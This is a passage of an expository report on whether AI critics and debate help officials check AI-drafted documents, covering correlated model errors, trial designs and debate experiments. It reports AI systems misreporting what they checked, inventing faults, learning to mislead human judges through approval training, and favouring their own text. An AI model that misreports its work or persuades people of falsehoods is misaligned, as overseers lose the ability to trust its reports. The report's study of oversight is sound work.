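A specific statement of what the critic checked might work better. For the bus paper, a critic could report: "I compared all 31 figures with the accounts. I could not open the scanned annex. I did not assess whether the council considered other options." The official would then know that the critic had not examined the annex or the alternatives, and a lack of criticisms there would no longer look like a clean result. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* gives some reason to expect a benefit,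 because people who see an answer become less willing to admit they don't know, and here the critic would give no answer on the points it had not checked.

This is a guess, because no experiment in this literature appears to have compared a critic that reports its gaps with one that does not. A statement of gaps could fail in two ways. Officials may start to ignore it after ten or so documents. It may also be wrong, because a language model that skipped a citation can still report that it checked all of them. An office should have ordinary code produce the statement from a log of the sources the critic opened and the checks it ran. The log would show whether the critic opened an annex, but not whether it read the annex properly.

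### What people learn from repeated use

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that experience alone is not enough for officials to learn which critiques to trust. In its first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and their reliance on accurate and inaccurate assistants gradually diverged. The second experiment, with 144 students, gave no such feedback, and the students' reliance did not change over the trials. They estimated that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the mixed and unhelpful ones, but they could not tell those two apart.

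Most approvers get no feedback on their decisions. If an official cuts a sound claim because of a false critique, nobody tells her, and an error she misses may surface only in a lawsuit two years later. An office could provide feedback by having someone check a small sample of accepted and rejected critiques each month and report the results to the people who made the decisions.

The help people need can also change as they gain skill. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters once they were more practised, the raters' unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their results on the difficult sentences, and the full output of reasoning, verdict and confidence made those results significantly worse. An official might benefit at first from a critic that gives a verdict, but do better a year later with one that only quotes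 the relevant passages.

### An experiment with people who sign

A simple trial could test the sceptics' view by giving a critic to one group of officials and not to another, but it couldn't show which features of a critique matter. A fuller version would use four drafts from the office's own AI system, each with ten known faults. Experts would have found some of these in the original drafts, and researchers would plant the rest. The researchers would set the critic's lists in advance. On each draft, half of the officials would see flags on five of the faults, the other half would see flags on the other five, and every list would also contain three false critiques. Each fault would then appear both with and without a flag, so the researchers could separate the effect of the flag from the difficulty of the fault. Gosciak and colleagues did something similar when they prepared a right and a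 wrong suggestion for the same question.

| Group | What the officials receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The draft and its sources only | How many faults officials find alone |
| 2 | A list of critiques in words | Whether a plain critic helps, and what it makes people overlook |
| 3 | The same list with passages quoted from the draft and the sources | Whether evidence improves the choice between true and false critiques |
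| 4 | As group 3, after writing down their own doubts about the main passages | Whether a first opinion protects against false critiques and silence |
| 5 | As group 3, with a log of what the critic did not check | Whether officials read the unchecked parts more carefully |

The third count, errors without a flag, determines how many officials the experiment needs. Suppose that people find a share *p* of these errors alone and a share *q* with the critic. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

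7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

independent observations. If the critic lowered the rate from 50% to 35%, that would be about 166. The observations are not independent, however, because a careful official finds many errors and a careless one finds few. With 20 unflagged faults per official and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the number must be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. That gives about 800 observations, or 40 officials in each group and 200 in all.

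Detecting a smaller effect would take a much larger trial. In the earlier calculation on weak arguments, the critic did harm once the official's success rate on the arguments the critic missed fell from 50% to below about 44%. Detecting that fall would take about 260 officials per group. No single office could supply that many, so several departments would have to run the trial together, perhaps with only the first three groups.

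The officials should work under their normal deadlines, with no sign of which drafts belong to the trial, since people who know that researchers have planted errors will look for them. They would have to agree in advance to take part, and somebody would have to make sure no test draft was published. The researchers should examine the signed versions as well as the decisions about each critique, because a draft that has lost ten faults and three sound paragraphs may be worse than the original, and a count of accepted flags would not show that.

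A single office can run a small part of this test without researchers. Once a month, it could add one false critique to a real list for each approver, record whether she accepts it, and tell her immediately afterwards so that she can restore the text. With ten approvers, this would produce 120 results in a year. If the approvers accepted 65% of the false critiques, as the students did when they gave no reasons, the office would know that its staff were mostly deferring to the critic.

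## Do drafting and critiquing models make the same mistakes?

An approver can judge only the critiques she receives. Suppose the government changed the hours of free bus travel for pensioners last spring, after the training data for both the drafter and the critic was collected. The draft of the council's bus paper gives the old hours. A critic without access to the current rules finds nothing wrong with them, so the error doesn't appear in the critiques the approver reads.

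### The arithmetic of a second check

Take two checkers that each miss a share *p* of the errors in a document. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing what one checker missed tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The table shows the results when each checker misses 20%.

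| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, three times as many as at a correlation of 0. The second checker is still worth having, because one alone would let 20% through. But a supplier who multiplies 20% by 20% and advertises a 4% miss rate has assumed that the checkers' misses are uncorrelated.

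The same reasoning applies to a drafter, although a drafter makes errors instead of missing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI systems that write and test software, gives the rate at which errors escape as the drafter's error rate times the critic's miss rate, plus the covariance between them. The covariance is positive when the critic tends to miss faults in the same passages that the drafter tends to get wrong.

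Suppose the drafter gets 2% of routine passages wrong and 18% of difficult ones, while the critic misses 10% of the faults in routine passages and 30% in difficult ones. If half the passages are difficult, the average rates are 10% and 20%, and multiplying them suggests that 2% of all passages will contain an undetected fault. The true figure is 2.8%, even though the two systems have nothing in common except that both do worse on the same passages. Ghanem argues that using the same model for both adds to this effect, because a model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to produce.

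### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models. To protect critical systems, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

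Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers.

Combining programs still prevented about 94% of failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a group of three about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed at most once or twice, so the actual failure rate was more than 20 times as high.

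The reply also reports that programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. A drafter and critic could likewise fail on the same passage for different reasons. For example, the drafter might misread a statistical table, and the critic, which handles statistics badly, might accept the result.

Supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, blamed the result on student programmers and loose methods. Knight and Leveson answered that a group led by NASA had reached the same conclusion with a different set of programs. The two researchers claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on the problem they studied.

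### The experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the agents' 69 programs passed an initial test. In 429 of a million test cases, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

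Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different company's tool did not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool.

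Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. More than half of the individual programs never failed, so there was usually little for voting to improve.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Changing the model made the most difference to which tests the programs failed, changing the language made a modest difference, and changing the instruction made almost none. Asking the model that wrote a draft to "act as a sceptical reviewer" may therefore not remove the shared errors, although being told to review is a bigger change than switching between the three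 styles in this study.

Voting among three or five programs written by different models achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that would be expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permitted, than on ordinary ones. If documents follow the same pattern, a second model will help least with unusual cases, where an approver is most likely to want help.

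### Giving the same wrong answer

An error goes unchallenged when the drafter and the critic have the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the critic will still object. For example, if a grant closes on 15 May but the drafter writes 1 May and the critic has learned 1 June, the critic's correction will be wrong, but the approver will look up the date.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a set of answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

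Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Sharing a basic design, or architecture, added nearly 8 points in the larger set. Two accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistake than two inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a critic from another company would therefore remove only a small part of the agreement.

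Google's text-unicorn and a model sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring their behaviour directly.

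Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the others' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer itself, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A critic that checks a draft against its own knowledge has the same weakness.

#### A measure of similarity

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this:

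(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42, where 0 means no more alike than independent models and 1 means identical. The full version uses each model's probability for every option, so it also reflects cases where one model was nearly certain and the other was almost guessing.

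AI judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across nine judges and 39 models. Part of this was because better models got better marks, and the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 once the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

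Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across different developers. If that continues, better critics will miss the errors that remain in better drafts. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weak ones. The studies used different tasks and models, and companies have since replaced most of those models, so neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how the current leading models behave on official documents.

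#### Hard questions

How much of this agreement is "excessive" depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than the usual baseline predicts if both answer the easy questions correctly and fail on the hard ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause of the excess agreement in their data.

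A critiquing model can miss a drafting model's error because both learned the same falsehood or because the question is hard. The approver is equally affected either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A critic from another developer may not have learned the falsehood, while a hard question probably needs better evidence or a specialist.

### Forecasting errors

A study of forecasting found a much higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about real events. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models act like one oracle with some noise.

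This number should not be used in the formula for two checkers, which requires a count of the faults each checker found or missed. A model that gives a 70% chance to something that never happens has an error of 0.7, but it has not missed a fault.

The correlation would also be high for forecasters with no knowledge, because both errors depend on the same outcome. If half the questions turned out "yes", the errors of two programs that chose random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of 0.75. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

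*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded only whether each forecast was right or wrong, which is closer to the data the formula requires. The correlation between copies of the same model averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 across model families. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. It is unknown whether missed faults are correlated as strongly as wrong forecasts, but if they were, and a model missed 20% of faults, a second copy would catch only about a quarter of those the first missed.

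### When a model reviews its own text

A critic may also rate a draft too highly because the text resembles its own. Ghanem cites research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models can recognise text they generated and tend to rate it more highly. This differs from a shared error, since the critic may be able to detect the fault and still give the draft a good mark. Removing the drafter's name would not fully solve the problem, because the critic may still recognise the wording.

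Most of this evidence concerns scores or verdicts. A critic that has to name a fault and quote the passage is less able to favor a familiar style, although it could still stop before finding every fault.

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as critics of labels that GPT-4o had given to images and short texts, such as whether a message was ironic. The critics, which included GPT-4o itself, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, so that people could review the most doubtful ones. The best critic was usually a different model, but GPT-4o remained "highly competitive" at criticising its own labels on most of the six datasets. Claude tended to do better on language tasks and GPT-4o and Gemini on image tasks, so choosing a capable critic may matter as much as choosing a different one.

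The critics did better when they reasoned step by step before giving an estimate. On four of the six datasets, this worked better than every other method tested, including one in which the critic read GPT-4o's own reasoning and argued against it. That gives some support for having a critic form its view before it sees the drafter's notes. But a label is much simpler to check than a policy paper, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

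### Why a critic can find its own model's faults

A critic built on the same model as the drafter can catch some errors, because some are slips that a model makes on one attempt and not on the next. It can't catch errors that come from the model's fixed beliefs. Saunders and colleagues' model found faults in its own summaries, and the correlation of 0.68 between copies is well short of 1, so not all mistakes are of the second kind.

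Finding a fault is also a different task from writing the passage, so a critic built on the drafter's model can still notice a wrong total. The drafter could have added up the column too, but its task didn't call for it. The difference between the tasks is less likely to help when the model lacks the necessary information, as with the new travel hours.

To catch errors caused by missing knowledge, the critic needs a record that does not depend on either model's training, such as the current rules on bus passes. Ghanem argues that rule-based tools make the check independent again for the faults they cover, because a program that compares two numbers has no learned habits to share with the drafter. This protection does not extend to other faults, and it also fails if the drafter and the critic use the same out-of-date source.

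Using a different model or a lookup doesn't help if the official's instructions are wrong. Some failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from an ambiguity in the specification that every agent received. If an official requests a paper on replacing three bus routes when council members asked about two, the drafter will write about three, and a critic that treats the request as correct will approve the draft. Someone who knows what the members wanted has to check the request.

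### How to measure shared errors in official drafts

None of these studies tested a drafter and a critic on official documents. An office could adapt Ghanem's proposal to compare how often the critic misses the drafter's own faults with how often it misses faults that someone planted independently. Equal miss rates suggest that the two models err independently, while a higher rate for the drafter's own faults suggests that they share errors.

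If the critic finds 70% of the planted faults but only 49% of the drafter's own, its miss rates are 30% and 51%, a ratio of 1.7. In the earlier formula for a critic's yield, *r* × (1 − *s*), its recall on unshared errors (*r*) is 70% and the fraction of the drafter's errors that it shares (*s*) is 30%.

That estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, any critic will appear to share the drafter's errors. An office can avoid this by having two models, A and B, draft papers from the same briefs, and having a critic built on each model review all the papers. Experts would first list the faults without seeing any critiques. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

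| Source of the faults | Missed by critic A | Missed by critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter A's papers | 50% | 35% |
| Drafter B's papers | 30% | 45% |

On average, the critics miss 47.5% of the faults made by their own model and 32.5% of those made by the other, a difference of 15 points. A weak critic or an easy set of papers can't produce this difference, because each critic and each set of papers counts equally on both sides of the comparison. A single ministry could collect enough faults to detect a difference of this size. That would take about 160 faults by the sample-size formula used for the trial with officials, or somewhat more if the faults cluster in a few papers.

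The office should run every critic with and without access to the sources, and report each kind of fault separately. If critics from the drafting model's developer catch wrong figures and citations as well as critics from another developer once both can open the records, a second supplier adds little there. If the other developer's critics still catch more weak arguments and missing options, using one is worth the cost for those faults. The office should also add to the test any faults that later audits or legal challenges uncover. It would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier replaced a model, because the new pair of models might share more or fewer errors than the old pair.

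## Is one critic enough, or should the approver hear both sides?

A critic that makes different mistakes from the drafter still makes mistakes. If told to find faults, it will usually report some even in a sound draft, as CriticGPT did when it invented bugs. One remedy is to have the drafter or another AI system answer each critique before the approver decides, so that she reads a case for the passage as well as a case against it.

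### How a debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the problem that a critique may be too hard for a person to judge. The critique may contain a flaw that someone else has to point out, and that objection may also be flawed. The paper proposes a game in which two equally capable AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

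"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a traveller asking two AI systems where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which is warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow this single line of argument until it reaches a point she can judge, without comparing everything about the two places.

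In the complexity analogy that Saunders and colleagues later used for critics, each extra round lets the person judge questions one level harder. With enough rounds of perfect play, she could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two other programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not.

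Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train AI systems, which could afterwards answer questions without debating. An approver would instead be reading debates between systems that may never have had that training. Irving and colleagues also allowed both debaters to defend the same answer, so neither would have to lie, but a critic ordered to find faults cannot agree that the draft is sound.

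### When the judge cannot see the source

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with hard reading questions about science fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and could show the judge short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debating team. In other sessions, for comparison, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

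Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser. In just over half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced the single adviser several months after they began collecting debates.

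When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate no longer had an advantage over a single adviser. Judges were 78% accurate after a debate and 80% accurate with a single adviser. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

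*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an approver who asks one AI system about a draft is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. How much she needs to hear an opposing view therefore depends partly on how well that system can defend a mistake.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on both sides. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so the debates nearly made up for the human judges not seeing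 it.

That result depended on quotations the judge could trust. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to ignore the others. In a test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the debaters could not quote and was highest when they could only quote, without arguing. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, the side with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

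A good case can also lose because its advocate presents it badly. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Similarly, an approver could cut a sound paragraph from a draft because the drafter's reply cited the wrong page.

### When the judge has the same information

Unlike the judges in those experiments, officials can usually open the sources. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with and without access to the debaters' information on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Weaker AI models stood in for human judges, so the results are only suggestive about people. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over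 answering the question alone.

Debate helped judges who could not see the article, but judges who read it did even better. This suggests that an official with half an hour and access to the cited study should read the study before reading two systems' arguments about it.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of debate, called "open debate", that resembles the review of a draft. The first debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, as a drafter would, and the second must oppose it, as a critic does. When the first debater was wrong, judges did much better than with a single adviser who had chosen the same wrong answer. When it was right, they did slightly worse. So a critic that must object to everything helps with bad passages but does some harm to good ones.

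Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the drafter is wrong. Let *w* be the share of passages with an error, *g* the gain in the approver's accuracy on those passages, and *l* the loss on the rest. Overall accuracy rises only if

*g* × *w* > *l* × (1 − *w*).

Suppose the gain on wrong passages is 20 percentage points and the loss on correct passages is 5. Opposition is worthwhile if more than 20% of the passages are wrong. On the text tasks without hidden information, Kenton and colleagues' first debater was wrong 16% of the time. At that rate, the approver would gain 3.2 points and lose 4.2. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If publishing a false claim is three times as bad as deleting a true one, the gain counts as 9.6 points and opposition is clearly worthwhile.

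An experiment with people found the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 participants questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

### When the judge already has an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people may simply believe what they want to hear. That risk may be greater for an official who has defended a policy for years than for someone judging a question about a science fiction story, who has no stake in the answer.

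In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans and others online, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o, with scientific sources to cite, either argued both sides or acted as a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Participants could ask questions between rounds.

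Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's lead over the single adviser was large among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was under five points and could have been due to chance.

The single adviser's results show the risk of relying on one critic. When the adviser was right, 74.7% of the judges who had been wrong changed their minds. But when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the same willingness to be persuaded misled about half of the judges who had been right, and only 49.3% kept their correct view.

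The newest experiment has a less encouraging result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

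However, guessing between two answers would produce 50%. Carro and colleagues split 507 people across five experiments, roughly 100 in each, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

The table compares the main results. The last column shows where judges stood before the session, if the researchers measured it, first for the debate group and then for the single-adviser group.

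| Subject and judges | Both sides | Single adviser | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4, human judges (2023) | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo, AI judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o, human judges (2025) | 70.1% | 60.0% | 63.2% and 61.4% |
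| Unfamiliar science, Claude Opus 4.5, human judges (2026) | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% and 51.3% |

Hearing both sides was better than hearing one in every row except the second. But the single adviser was wrong half the time by design, and any critic an office would buy should be right far more often. The fairer comparison is with the last column, where the gains range from 7 to 28 points. The gains were largest when the debaters could show the judge genuine passages from a text she could not see. The 2026 debaters had no special access to the answers, but the subjects and participants also differed, so the quotations may not explain the whole difference.

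Weaker AI models are not a reliable substitute for the human judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work comparing four kinds of oversight. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in strength, but every method did worse as the system under review grew stronger.

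### When persuasion outruns truth

A model can become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after ordinary training on human approval, which was not intended to make them deceptive. After the training, people were worse at judging the models' answers. Their rate of accepting wrong answers as right rose by 24% on reading questions and by 18% on programming problems.

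A supplier could repeat this mistake with a critic. If it trains the critic on which critiques officials accept, the critic will learn to write what officials find convincing, including some false critiques. CriticGPT's raters could check critiques against planted bugs, but a record of what officials accepted doesn't show which critiques were correct.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems competed against laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

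The researchers attributed the AI's advantage to how much information it can produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human writing speed and length, coached experts could match it. The experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they ended up with true beliefs, so they don't show that critics mislead officials. But they give little reason to expect an official to win an argument with a critic that is wrong.

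A second AI system could make the contest more equal. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers. When two AI systems debated instead, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is probably the best evidence for letting the drafter reply.

But the two sides need to be about equally strong, as Irving and colleagues noted. An office that follows the rules on independence might pair a leading company's drafter with a weaker critic from elsewhere. The drafter could then persuade the approver to dismiss correct critiques. Equal word limits would help a little, but they would not make the weaker system better at choosing evidence.

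### A critique, a reply and the page that decides between them

Suppose the council's draft bus paper gives the subsidy for minibuses in a neighbouring county's trial as £9.20 per trip, compared with £11.40 per passenger on the council's own buses. The critic objects that the £9.20 leaves out the cost of the telephone booking line. The drafter replies that nothing is missing, because the cost table in the trial report includes overheads.

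An approver who stopped here would keep the sentence. But the critic then quotes page 31 of the report, which states that a separate grant of £84,000 paid for the booking line. The trial covered 30,000 trips, so the line added £2.80 per trip and brought the full subsidy to £12.00. At that figure, minibuses would cost more than the buses they replace. The drafter answers that the council already has a telephone line for school transport, which could take the bookings at little extra cost.

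The approver can settle most of this herself if she has the report. She has to confirm that page 31 contains the quoted words, and that the overheads in the cost table don't already include the grant, since otherwise the £84,000 would count twice. She can check the division in a few seconds. The report doesn't cover the last point, so she has to ask the school transport office whether its staff have time for more calls.

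Without the report, the approver has two confident accounts and no basis for choosing between them. The reply could then leave her worse off than the critique alone, because it gives her a plausible reason to reject a correct objection. Each side should therefore have to quote a passage that she can open, and ordinary code should confirm that the passage exists.

Checking a passage won't settle some disputes. The critic might object that a six-month trial is too short to justify a ten-year contract, and the drafter might reply that bookings had levelled off by the fourth month. The approver can check the bookings, but she may not know whether two steady months are enough. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits it doesn't know and can justify that answer. An office could likewise let both systems report that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the approver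 could then ask a transport planner.

A debate also covers only what the critic raises, so if the critic overlooks the pupils who catch the 7.40 bus, neither side will mention them.

### The cost in reading time

Rahman and colleagues' participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim, including time for their own questions. The official with the 90-page notice spent about five minutes on each critique. At those rates, 20 critiques would take her 100 minutes to review on their own and 220 minutes if each came with a debate, while reading the entire notice would take 180 minutes.

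The approver could save time by reading a debate only when the drafting model contests a critique. If it contests 5 of the 20, she needs about 130 minutes. She still has to check the other 15 critiques against the source, because a model that tends to give in to objections may concede even when its passage is sound.

Fewer rounds would also save time, but the evidence on whether they hurt accuracy is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges did as well after one round as after three. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a third of the human judges' mistakes came when they stopped after the first round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could respond. In the bus example, the first reply was misleading and the second critique corrected it. A reasonable compromise is to let the critic answer each reply once and then stop.

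The approver can also limit herself to the disputes she is sure about. When Khan and colleagues set aside the debates in which judges were less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. At that rate, an official with 20 disputes would settle 13 with about one mistake and send 7 to a colleague. Officials may be worse at knowing when they are right. Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

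Another way to shorten the reading is to have the two systems try to resolve their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes this and compares it with debate and with two advisers who never see each other's arguments. In an office, the approver might receive one short statement of what the systems agree on and what is still in dispute. The risk is that the critic drops a valid objection because the drafter sounds confident, and the approver never learns of it.

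### What would settle the question

Researchers could add the drafter's reply to the trial with officials described earlier. One group would receive critiques with passages quoted from the sources. A second would also receive the drafter's reply and the critic's answer, with equal word limits. A third would see only the passages each side had chosen, without any argument. The third group matters because quotations alone worked best for Khan and colleagues' AI judges and, in a different task, for Jain and colleagues' human raters. If the second group did no better than the third, the arguments would only give officials more to read.

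The critiques should come from a critic the office would actually use, including its usual share of false ones. Experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time exaggerate the benefit of hearing the other side. The researchers would also have to check beforehand which critiques were correct, ideally by asking experts who had not seen the replies.

The main measure would be the share of false critiques that officials accept. The students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of flawed suggestions. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 41% to 30% would take about 290 independent decisions in each group. If each official saw 12 false critiques over several drafts, and the correlation between one person's decisions were again 0.2, each group would need just under 80 officials.

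The researchers should also record how long each decision takes and how many correct critiques officials reject, since a persuasive reply can cause that error too.

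## Can a machine check replace the human one? What courts have decided

However many AI systems critique a draft, one person signs it, and courts have had to decide what that signature requires when AI wrote the text. Lawyers and people who represent themselves approve what they file by signing it. When a filing turns out to contain invented cases, the judge often explains publicly what went wrong. Courts have a larger public record of people signing unchecked AI text than any other kind of office.

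### The count, and whether it is falling

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which courts call "hallucinations". Hicks put the total at more than 2,000 worldwide in mid-November 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

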